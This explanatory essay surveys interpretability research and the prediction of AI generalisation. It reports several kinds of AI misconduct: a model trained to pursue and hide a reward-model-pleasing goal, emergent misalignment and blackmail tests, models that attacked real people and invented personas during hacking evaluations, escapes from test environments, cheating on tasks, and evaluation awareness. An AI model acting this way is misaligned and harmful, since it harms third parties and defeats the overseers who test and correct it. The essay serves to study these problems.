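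Other networks add differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues named the rotation method "clock", found networks that use another they called "pizza", and showed that one network can run several methods in parallel. Researchers also proposed that networks combine permutations (reorderings of a list) using a generalised rotation method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a later group trained networks under identical conditions and found that they use a different method. So even for tiny networks, researchers have to check whether an explanation of one network holds for another.

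Theorists have begun to explain where these methods come from. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that the random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron ends up with. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of training to give interpretability this kind of help.

### Many concepts in the same neurons

Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models contain more and bigger circuits. In large language models, a typical neuron also responds to many unrelated things, a problem the clock network mostly didn't have. Researchers think this happens partly because of superposition, meaning that the models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

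Suppose a network has only two neurons but needs to represent three concepts. It could give each concept its own combination of activity:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Tax | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Rain | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can check for a concept by multiplying each neuron's activity by the matching number in that concept's row and adding the results. A text about cats produces the activity (1, 0). The check for cats gives 1 and the other two give −0.5, so the network can treat anything below zero as absent. A text about both cats and tax produces (0.5, 0.87), and both checks give about 0.5. A text about all three concepts produces (0, 0), so the checks detect none of them. This works as long as few concepts occur together. But someone who looks only at neuron 1 sees −0.5 for both tax and rain and cannot tell them apart.

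A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this packing. It is a second network that takes the model's activity at one point and rebuilds it as a sum of features, each with a direction (like a row of the table) and a strength. It usually has many more features than the model has neurons at that point. In a simple version, training reduces

squared error of the rebuilt activity + λ × total strength of the features

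where λ sets how heavily the features count. In the example, the autoencoder could rebuild (1, 0) from cats at a strength of 1. It could also use cats at 2 with tax and rain at 1 each, since the extra parts cancel out. Neither version has any error, but the total strength is 1 in the first and 4 in the second, so training favours the explanation with one concept.

Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find, so they label each feature afterward by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. These labels may be too broad or wrong. The autoencoder also never reconstructs the model's activity exactly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post from Google DeepMind, reports that the error is significant and shows no sign of going away. The post adds that it is unclear how small the error would have to be before people could rely on the features.

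### From Dallas to Austin

Explaining a model's answer requires knowing how its features affect one another, which a list of features leaves out. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (March 2025) introduced a way to trace these effects. They trained a large set of features to replace the model's neurons, so that each feature's output feeds into later features. For a particular prompt, they could then calculate how much one feature contributed to another by multiplying the first feature's activity by the strength of the connection between them. If a feature for Dallas had an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.6 to a feature for Texas, it would add 1.2 to the Texas feature's input.

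*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have worked out the state first or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The traced graph showed a chain from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin, as well as a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

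The researchers then tested the chain in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". That result would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

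In another example, Claude was writing a poem and had to rhyme with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it began the next line, and changing those features changed how the line ended. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they studied. In the rest, either the model had not planned or the method had missed the plan.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published cases a biased sample, and say that what they found even in these cases covers only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

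Some of the computation gets lost at every stage. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons of a small 18-layer model with features, the result chose the same next token as the original half the time. This test left out the cases the original got wrong and the easiest ones, where it was at least 80% confident. To study a single prompt, they add correction terms that make the outputs match, but nobody can interpret these terms. They then remove the less important parts of the graph, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. The remaining graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, which people have to group by hand.

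The method also doesn't explain attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between words, so a graph shows what information moved but not why. When the 18-layer model completed an acronym for the "National Digital Analytics Group", the graph showed hardly any influence from the word "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this word mainly affected attention, so the method missed its influence.

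A graph can show fewer steps than the model took. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small logical model whose workings the researchers knew. The type of feature that Anthropic used could replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same outputs. The penalty that keeps the number of active features low can encourage this. Preliminary evidence suggests that similar errors occur in real language models. The Dallas result is better supported than most because the California test changed the original model's answer, but a graph without such a test is only a hypothesis.

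Other researchers can at least check the method. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have built their own versions for small open models, and Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies the method to a case where the right answer is already known.

### Searching for a hidden goal

An explanation can be interesting without being useful. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic used an auditing game to test whether explanations are useful. They trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it.

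*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how a version of this model acquired its goal. Anthropic first trained it on documents about an invented University of Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the AI systems that score answers during training. The biases included favoring chocolate in recipes and penalizing advice to see a doctor. Anthropic then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Its underlying goal was to get high scores from reward models, even where they were wrong.

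The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found its hidden goal, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. Some of the successful work used sparse autoencoders, and this seemed to be good evidence that they could reveal a hidden goal.

Later results made that less convincing. Bricken and colleagues gave the task to AI agents and found that an agent could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the successful autoencoder had mostly worked as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. That is still useful to a developer who has such documents, but a real model could pick up a bad goal without any particular document being responsible.

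Google DeepMind's interpretability team was also disappointed by sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them, mainly measuring how accurately they rebuilt a model's activity with few features, but it learned more by trying to use them. For example, the team built probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property from a model's internal activity, and predicted that those made from a few readable features would hold up better on unfamiliar kinds of input. The prediction was mostly wrong. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means making a model forget something. When Anthropic tried to suppress a model's awareness that it was being tested, sparse autoencoders did not beat a much simpler method.

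Sparse autoencoders were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for. For instance, researchers used them to find that models internally distinguish people and places they can recall facts about from ones they cannot. Google DeepMind concluded that researchers with a definite question usually do better to build a set of examples for it. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but still considers them a powerful tool for discovery.

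### Turning activity into words

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a tool whose output people can simply read. A natural language autoencoder works as follows:

1. Researchers record the model's internal activity at one token.
2. A modified copy of the model turns that activity into a few short passages of text.
3. A second modified copy sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activity.
4. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activity is close to the original.

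The researchers score the result with

1 − (average squared error / average squared error from always guessing the mean activity)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. The autoencoders in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their text misses 20% to 40% of the variation in activity.

Anthropic tried the new tool on the auditing game, again with an AI agent as the auditor, but this time the agent had no access to the data that had given the model its goal. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent found the hidden motivation between 12% and 15% of the time with the tool, and less than 3% without it. Sparse autoencoders trained on general data did not reliably help. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the tool's text for that answer mentioned known biases of reward models. The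 tool could therefore reveal a goal through the model's own activity, but it usually failed to do so.

The text may be invented, because training rewards text that helps to rebuild the activity, whether or not it is true. The explanations do contain falsehoods, such as the claim that a prompt included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it did not. Longer training made the explanations more informative but did not make false claims about the prompt less common.

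Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for ways to separate true claims from false ones. Claims were more often true when they described the general theme of a text rather than its details, or when they appeared in the explanations for several nearby tokens. The researchers also deleted individual claims and rebuilt the activity without them. On average, deleting a true claim made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but the differences were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. These findings all concern claims about the prompt, which anyone can check against the prompt itself, whereas there is no such check for claims about what a model believes.

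The researchers therefore looked for indirect evidence. The explanations indicated evaluation awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a common programming test, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations with Claude. If the tool detects evaluation awareness, its readings should fall when a test becomes more realistic. The researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests, and the readings fell or stayed the same in every case, although some of the changes were small enough to be chance. The readings also rose and fell as expected when the researchers strengthened or weakened the model's internal signal for being tested.

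This is decent evidence that the tool tracks something real, but the 26% figure should not be taken literally. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each answer and counted the answer if the explanation for any of them mentioned a test. In a test where the model could commit blackmail, this method counted a smaller share of answers than the share in which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test, so the tool missed some suspicions that the model had stated outright.

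The tool is most convincing when it leads to evidence outside the model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's explanations kept describing the user as a native Russian speaker, even before the conversation gave any clear sign of this. The researchers guessed that the training data contained translated questions with untranslated answers, and later found examples that matched. These examples confirmed the part of the explanation that mattered, so nobody had to trust all of it.

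A natural language autoencoder describes what the activity at one point in a model seems to contain, but it cannot show the algorithm that produced that activity. For the clock network, Nanda and colleagues could write down the steps of its calculation and replace neurons with formulas. The autoencoder also uses a second large language model to explain the first, and nobody can fully explain the second one either.

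### Two teams change their aims

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both once wanted to explain neural networks completely. Google DeepMind's team announced a new aim in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Neel Nanda, who had worked out the clock algorithm, co-wrote the paper. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence and tests its methods on measurable tasks, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. It tries the simplest available method first and develops new ones only if that fails.

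The team gave several reasons. It was disappointed by its own and others' progress towards complete explanations. Most methods also worked poorly on large models that use tools and write long chains of thought. When researchers disable one part of a network in an experiment, other parts may compensate, which makes the disabled part look less important than it was. Finally, the team wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, and preferably sooner, because it took seriously the possibility that very powerful AI would arrive in two to five years.

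A year later, on 3 December 2026, Anthropic's team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now focuses more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studying models at other levels of abstraction.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly about what newer models do. They can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read the chain of thought may miss more of that reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic's interpretability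 researchers now spend a lot of time investigating why.

These announcements could mean that the attempt at full explanation has failed, or that more urgent work has pushed it aside. Google DeepMind's account fits the first reading fairly well. Its researchers spent much of 2024 on the leading method, which then disappointed them on several practical tasks. Anthropic's account fits the second reading better. The team had new problems to work on but has not dropped its old tools, and its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) still includes new work on sparse autoencoders.

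Neither announcement is evidence that a full explanation is impossible. Google DeepMind says it cannot rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with enough time and investment. It also recommends judging that work by its results on practical tasks. That rule protects researchers from fooling themselves, but it could undervalue basic research. The clock result, for example, advanced understanding even though using a neural network to add hours had no practical value.

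Either reading supports the view that understanding will come too late, at least for full explanation. If the methods have failed, researchers have to find better ones while models keep improving. If urgent work has displaced them, it is because capable models are already causing trouble that nobody can fully explain. The explanation view can still be right if partial explanations are enough, and both teams are now working in the hope that they will be.

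### Who still wants a full explanation

Some researchers think the two teams gave up too early. Nick Cammarata, at Goodfire, argues that networks are more readable than most of his colleagues believed. Goodfire has considerable money to try to read them. According to the Longterm Wiki, the company was worth $1.25 billion in February 2026. Its funding partly addresses Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint that interpretability lacks resources, although companies still spend far more on making models capable.

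OpenAI has tried to build networks that are easier to explain. In November 2025, its researchers described small language models trained with most of the weights forced to zero. Each neuron has only a few connections, so concepts are less likely to mix. For some simple tasks, the researchers could trace the whole circuit. One circuit chose the quotation mark that closes a piece of text in computer code, which must match the opening mark.

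If inherently interpretable models worked at full size, researchers might avoid much of the trouble with superposition. They could also use the models to test whether mechanisms are messy by nature or only because ordinary training lets them mix. The main obstacle is cost. Google DeepMind acknowledged some progress on these models but saw no sign that they would become cheap enough to compete with leading ones. A developer that adopted them might understand its models better but fall behind in capability.

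### Anthropic's 2027 target

Anthropic's goal is to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. It could meet that goal without explaining any model completely, so the team's change of aim probably improves its chances. But the published results from 2026 are far from reliable detection.

In the auditing game, an agent that could use natural language autoencoders but not the training data missed the hidden motivation at least 85% of the time. If each audit independently had a 13% chance of success, repeating it ten times would find the motivation at least once about 75% of the time, but someone would then have to pick out the correct report from the ten. The audited model was also a small one from 2024, and the researchers had planted the problem themselves. The newest models are more capable, and nobody knows in advance what problems they have.

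The computation required also limits detection. A natural language autoencoder generates hundreds of tokens for every token it explains, so it is impractical to run on whole transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. A model working on a long programming task can easily exceed that. Anthropic can examine suspicious passages, but it has to identify them first. In the incidents Lindsey mentions, researchers used interpretability to investigate models that had already misbehaved.

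Anthropic will almost certainly miss the target if "by 2027" means the start of the year, which is less than a month away. If it means the end of the year, the company has time for at least one more round of tools and models. A convincing success would be an audit that found nine out of ten hidden faults of different kinds in one of its most capable models, with few false alarms and without using the training data.

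## Can a model's behaviour in new situations be foreseen?

Even if an audit found every existing fault in a model, its developer would not know how the model would act in situations that nobody has tested. Researchers use the term generalisation for how a model behaves on inputs and in situations unlike those it was trained on. All useful models have to generalise, because no developer can train a model on every request it will receive. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly found models generalising in ways that hardly anyone expected. They could often explain these results within months, but their failure to predict them is the best evidence for the view that capabilities will outrun understanding.

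### Bad code and hostile answers

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported giving GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, extra training on 6,000 programming examples. In each one, a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security hole and didn't mention it. When the researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, some of its answers were hostile or dangerous. It wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and it chose Nazi leaders as dinner party guests.

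The model gave answers of this kind about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The rate was about 6% on a larger set of questions they had fixed in advance, which is probably the fairer figure. They called the effect emergent misalignment, a misaligned model being one that acts against what its developers intended. In a version published in *Nature* in January 2026, they reported rates as high as 50% in newer models.

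A model trained on secure code behaved normally, and so did a model trained on the same insecure code in examples where users had asked for it, for instance to teach a computer security class. The insecure code alone therefore did not cause the hostility. The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain phrase. It gave hostile answers when the phrase was present and hardly any when it was absent, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

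Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers to rate how surprising they would find each result on a list that mixed the real results with invented ones. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise for Nazis and the hostility to humans. They would presumably have done even worse without the list, because recognising a plausible result is easier than predicting it.

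In June 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI published an explanation. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model's internal activity before and after harmful training. One feature that had become stronger was normally most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. When they strengthened it in a model without the harmful training, the model gave misaligned answers, and when they weakened it in a misaligned model, the answers improved. They also found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples made the misaligned model behave normally again.

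Their method also gave some warning. When only a small part of the training data was bad, the feature sometimes became more active while the test for misaligned answers still found none.

In August 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which has called shaping a model's character "more of an art than a science", found patterns of activity that control traits such as malice, flattery and making up facts. By measuring how strongly a set of training data activated one of these patterns, they could estimate how much the data would change the trait before they trained on it. This method can predict changes only in traits that someone has already named. Before Betley's experiment, nobody had a reason to check a collection of programming exercises for malice.

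### Liking owls by way of numbers

Another surprise came in July 2025, when Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write thousands of lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers from the lists, then trained a copy of the original model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Lists from a model without the instruction about owls had no such effect.

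Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. It can also transmit dangerous traits. When a model with emergent misalignment wrote the numbers, a copy trained on them gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Developers often train one model on another's output after filtering out harmful material, but this result suggests that filtering may not be enough.

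The trait passed reliably from teacher to student only when both models had started from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues gave a proof that explains why. If the two start with identical weights and the teacher then changes slightly, one small enough step of training the student on any of the teacher's outputs generally moves the student's weights closer to the teacher's, and never moves them further away.

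Suppose both models start with the same two weights and answer a question about numbers by adding those weights together. How much they like owls depends only on the first weight. Training the teacher to like owls raises its first weight by 0.2, so its answer to the number question also rises by 0.2. The student is then trained to match that answer. Both weights affect the answer equally, so the learning rule raises each by 0.1. The two models now give the same answer, and the student has acquired half of the teacher's extra liking for owls. In a network that started from different weights, the liking for owls might depend on weights that training on the number question hardly changes.

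Simon Schrodi and colleagues later traced much of the effect to a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Excluding those tokens from training mostly stopped the transfer, and rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. Subliminal learning is better explained than emergent misalignment because researchers have a proof for a simple case and a remedy that follows from the cause. The proof uses decades-old mathematics, but researchers worked it out only after they had observed the effect.

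### Predicting from character

A good theory of generalisation would cover many such cases and let developers predict the next one. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a candidate in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a language model learns to imitate many different characters during pre-training, because it has to predict text by and about real people, fictional heroes and imaginary robots. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant that users talk to.

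To predict the effect of a training example, we ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Training should make the Assistant more like that character. For example, someone who deliberately puts security holes in a customer's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training the Assistant on such code makes it more malicious in general.

The reasoning resembles Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest, competent programmer would give an insecure answer without being asked in 1% of cases, and a malicious or careless one in 50%. Multiplying each character's probability by the chance that it would give the answer, and rescaling the results to add up to 100%, gives the following:

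| | Honest and competent | Malicious | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| After one insecure answer | 49% | 25% | 25% |
| After two insecure answers | 2% | 49% | 49% |

If the user asks for insecure code to use in a class, all three characters would supply it, so the answer gives no evidence about which of them is writing. The probabilities stay at 98%, 1% and 1%. This explains why the model trained on such requests remained harmless in Betley's experiment. Other researchers based a remedy on this idea, called inoculation prompting, in which developers reword training requests so that an undesirable answer becomes acceptable.

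The theory also covers stranger cases. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it began to answer as if it were in the nineteenth century, for example by giving the number of US states as 38. Another model, which had learned about an assistant called Pangolin only from documents stating that it answers in German, answered in German when told to be Pangolin.

These are good explanations, but almost all of the results were known before Marks and colleagues published the theory in February 2026. They claim no originality for the underlying idea, which others had discussed since 2022. Experts therefore had access to the idea before emergent misalignment surprised them in 2025, but it evidently did not lead them to expect that result. One reason is that, as the table shows, the malicious programmer and the careless one become equally likely, but only the malicious one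 would want to enslave humanity. Without knowing each character's initial probability in the model, nobody could have calculated whether hostile answers would appear 1% or 50% of the time.

The theory also has trouble explaining subliminal learning. A list of numbers reveals almost nothing about its writer's favourite animal, and if it did contain a clue, models with different starting weights should be able to pick it up too.

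Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the theory is. The underlying model might have aims of its own behind the Assistant character, in which case studying that character would be a poor guide to what the system will do. They would count behaviour extremely unlike that of any person or fictional character as evidence against the theory, but concede that such cases are often hard to judge. Training data contains so many characters that most behaviour will fit one of them. A much stronger test would be to forecast which traits a new set of training data will produce, and how often, and to publish the forecast before anyone trains on it.

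### Reasons carried over better than refusals

The closest thing to such a forecast comes from Anthropic's work on training models to behave well. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models on fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI working for a company learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In others, the AI could sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average.

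Training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved properly, the obvious remedy, helped surprisingly little. Training on answers that also explained why the bad action was wrong worked much better. The most efficient data were conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked the model for advice, even though these did not resemble the test at all.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
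|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, with ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More dilemmas with ethical reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The rate depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each piece to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

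On a broader set of automated checks, the model trained to give advice also did best overall. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, on dilemmas similar to the test. It almost never committed blackmail, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. Training on something close to a test can therefore stop the test from detecting a model's tendency to misbehave without reducing that tendency much.

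Kutasov and colleagues then reasoned that if advice worked by teaching principles, documents about the constitution should work too. They also suspected that a model falls back on what it learned in pre-training, including science fiction about evil AIs, when it meets an unfamiliar situation. Claude Sonnet 4 had indeed misbehaved more when the AI in the story was not called Claude. So they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, most of which had nothing to do with blackmail. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

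This result supports the persona selection model, which recommends giving models good fictional examples to imitate. The researchers had reasons to expect the result before they ran the experiment, but they could predict only that behaviour would improve, not by how much. They also do not fully understand why documents work better than conversations containing the same information, and they write that such gaps limit their ability to predict how the methods will behave in new settings. Seven months later Jack Lindsey, a co-author of the persona selection model, was still saying that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

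### When the tests reached real systems

Anthropic had applied these methods to every model it released from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. In 2026, some of those models faced a new situation that nobody had planned. Developers and governments test models' hacking ability by asking them to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. In several of these tests, the models attacked real people and companies.

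The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found such a case in July. According to its *Incident Report*, UK AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave them internet access. In ten runs, a model acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected.

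In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. UK AISI had not told the models to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. It wrote that the behaviour was "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate".

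Anthropic found four more incidents in its own tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an error in the set-up had connected them. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked a password, which the model used to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target.

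Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which disclosed the first three cases, treated them mainly as operational failures, since the models had repeatedly written that the internet they could see was simulated. Weeks later, in September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and that they had been reckless in pursuing the task. It regretted having made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them.

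Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at UK AISI reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5. Their paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, describes "motivated reasoning" in the model. Mythos 5 inferred that a project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. It also often continued an attack in circumstances where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm a real person. The researchers suggest that its alignment training may have carried over to direct questions better than to long, difficult tasks.

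Neither investigation established where the motivated reasoning came from. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favours models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish a task, but call their evidence indirect. Anthropic, which can see the training data, found examples of biased reasoning there but could not identify a single root cause. The biased reasoning did not increase as training went on, which counts against the simplest version of Järviniemi and colleagues' explanation.

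It is also unclear whether the problem is getting better. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later Claude models. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that later Claude models were much more likely to recognise that they were being tested for alignment, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

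Before the incidents, Anthropic knew what kinds of fault its models had. It had already reported milder recklessness, and one of its models had justified fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. But the company did not foresee how serious these faults would become when a hacking exercise had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Its tests before release had never included such an exercise. They now include one, but the company considers it likely that other gaps remain.

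### Why Apollo Research changed its agenda

Adding each incident to the next round of tests still leaves developers unprepared for the next new kind of incident. Apollo Research, best known for testing models for scheming (secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend), decided that better tests of present models would not be enough. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced that the organisation's research had moved from such tests to whether and how scheming will arise in future systems.

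Apollo Research's *We Need a Science of Scheming* (January 2026) argues that a test can find scheming in an existing model but cannot show how larger-scale training will change it. The same behaviour can have several causes, and training may reduce some and make others worse. Suppose a model hides a mistake from its user. If it misunderstood the instructions, a more capable successor should do this less. If training had rewarded mistakes that went unnoticed, more of the same training should make the model hide mistakes more often. Apollo would like to find scaling laws for scheming, which would let developers use small models to forecast it in larger ones, as they already do for loss.

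Nobody has found such a law yet. Apollo Research was still arguing on 3 December 2026 for a science of how reinforcement learning changes models, according to the publication list in its *A Science of Scheming*. Testing may also come too late. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, and Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

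### Explained afterwards, missed beforehand

Explaining an event after it has happened is easier than predicting it, because the investigator knows which of many possible behaviours to explain. The explanation view does well on this easier task. Researchers found a feature behind emergent misalignment within about four months, and proved a theorem about subliminal learning in the same paper that reported it. Both causes were much simpler than someone who doubts that AI can be explained even in principle would have expected. The cybersecurity incidents are a weaker success, because investigators in two cases described what went wrong in the models' reasoning but did not find out why the models reasoned that way.

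The evidence on prediction clearly favours the view that capabilities will outrun understanding. Experts did not expect emergent misalignment, and neither Anthropic nor UK AISI foresaw how far their models would go. The view that science can explain advanced AI has some support, because Anthropic has estimated how training data will change a named trait, and researchers correctly guessed that documents and stories would improve behaviour. These successes are modest, and in both cases the researchers already knew what they were looking for.

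This comparison is somewhat unfair to the explanation view, because correct expectations, unlike surprises, usually go unpublished. Models behave roughly as their developers intend in most new situations, since otherwise nobody would pay for them, and 112 of UK AISI's 122 runs stayed within bounds. But people can make that sort of prediction without a theory, as the bank's clerk did with the cheque reader.

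Failing to predict a model's behaviour matters more when the first surprise does more harm. The model that praised Nazis did so in an experiment, where researchers had time to study it. The software maintainer was dealing with Mythos 5 before anyone at UK AISI knew, and the attack failed because the maintainer read the code carefully.

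## Can AI do the explaining?

Researchers needed about four months to find the feature behind emergent misalignment. If AI systems could do such work in an afternoon, understanding might catch up with capabilities. But the same systems can help developers build more capable models, so faster research does not necessarily close the gap.

### When faster research would close the gap

Suppose dangerous AI systems are three years away and the tools to explain them are four years away. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, the systems arrive after 18 months and the tools after two years. People then rely on unexplained systems for six months instead of a year, but the systems improve as much in those six months as they would have in the year. For the tools to arrive first, AI would have to make explanation research about 2.7 times as fast, since four years of work would have to fit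 into 18 months. In general, understanding arrives in time if

speed-up of explanation / speed-up of capability > years until explanation / years until capability

with the years on the right counted at today's pace. In the example, the right-hand side is 4/3.

How much AI speeds up a project depends heavily on the work it can't speed up. If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast, the whole project becomes

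1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times as fast. The table uses invented shares and assumes that AI does its part ten times as fast.

| Project | Share that AI speeds up | What takes up the rest | Speed of the whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a model more capable | 50% | Waiting for large experiments | 1.8 times |
| Explaining a model, with automatic checks | 90% | Waiting for small experiments | 5.3 times |
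| Explaining a model, with checks by people | 50% | Small experiments (10%) and checking (40%) | 1.8 times |

The second row is the hopeful case. Anthropic has pointed out that safety research usually needs far less computing power than training a leading model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Capability research may benefit less from faster researchers, because they still have to wait for experiments. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guesses that research labour would have to speed up about fivefold to double the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic thought that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed so far.

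The third row shows how slow checking could cancel that advantage. Developers can score many capability gains automatically. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a test in which Claude must speed up a small model's training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Explanations have no such automatic score, and substitute measures can mislead, as Google DeepMind's team found when it judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activity.

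Safety research can benefit just as much when it does have a score. In one Anthropic experiment, AI agents studied how a weak model can train a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as the weak one, and 100% meant it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week, while the agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. It still suggests that having a good score matters more than whether the research is about safety or capability.

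Even a good score becomes unreliable if the model cheats. METR (2026) could not clearly measure GPT-5.6 Sol's skill at software tasks because it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR could detect this by reading the record of the model's actions. It would be harder to notice if an AI doing research presented a convenient explanation instead of the true one.

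### How much research AI already does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work in August, but did none of it entirely on its own.

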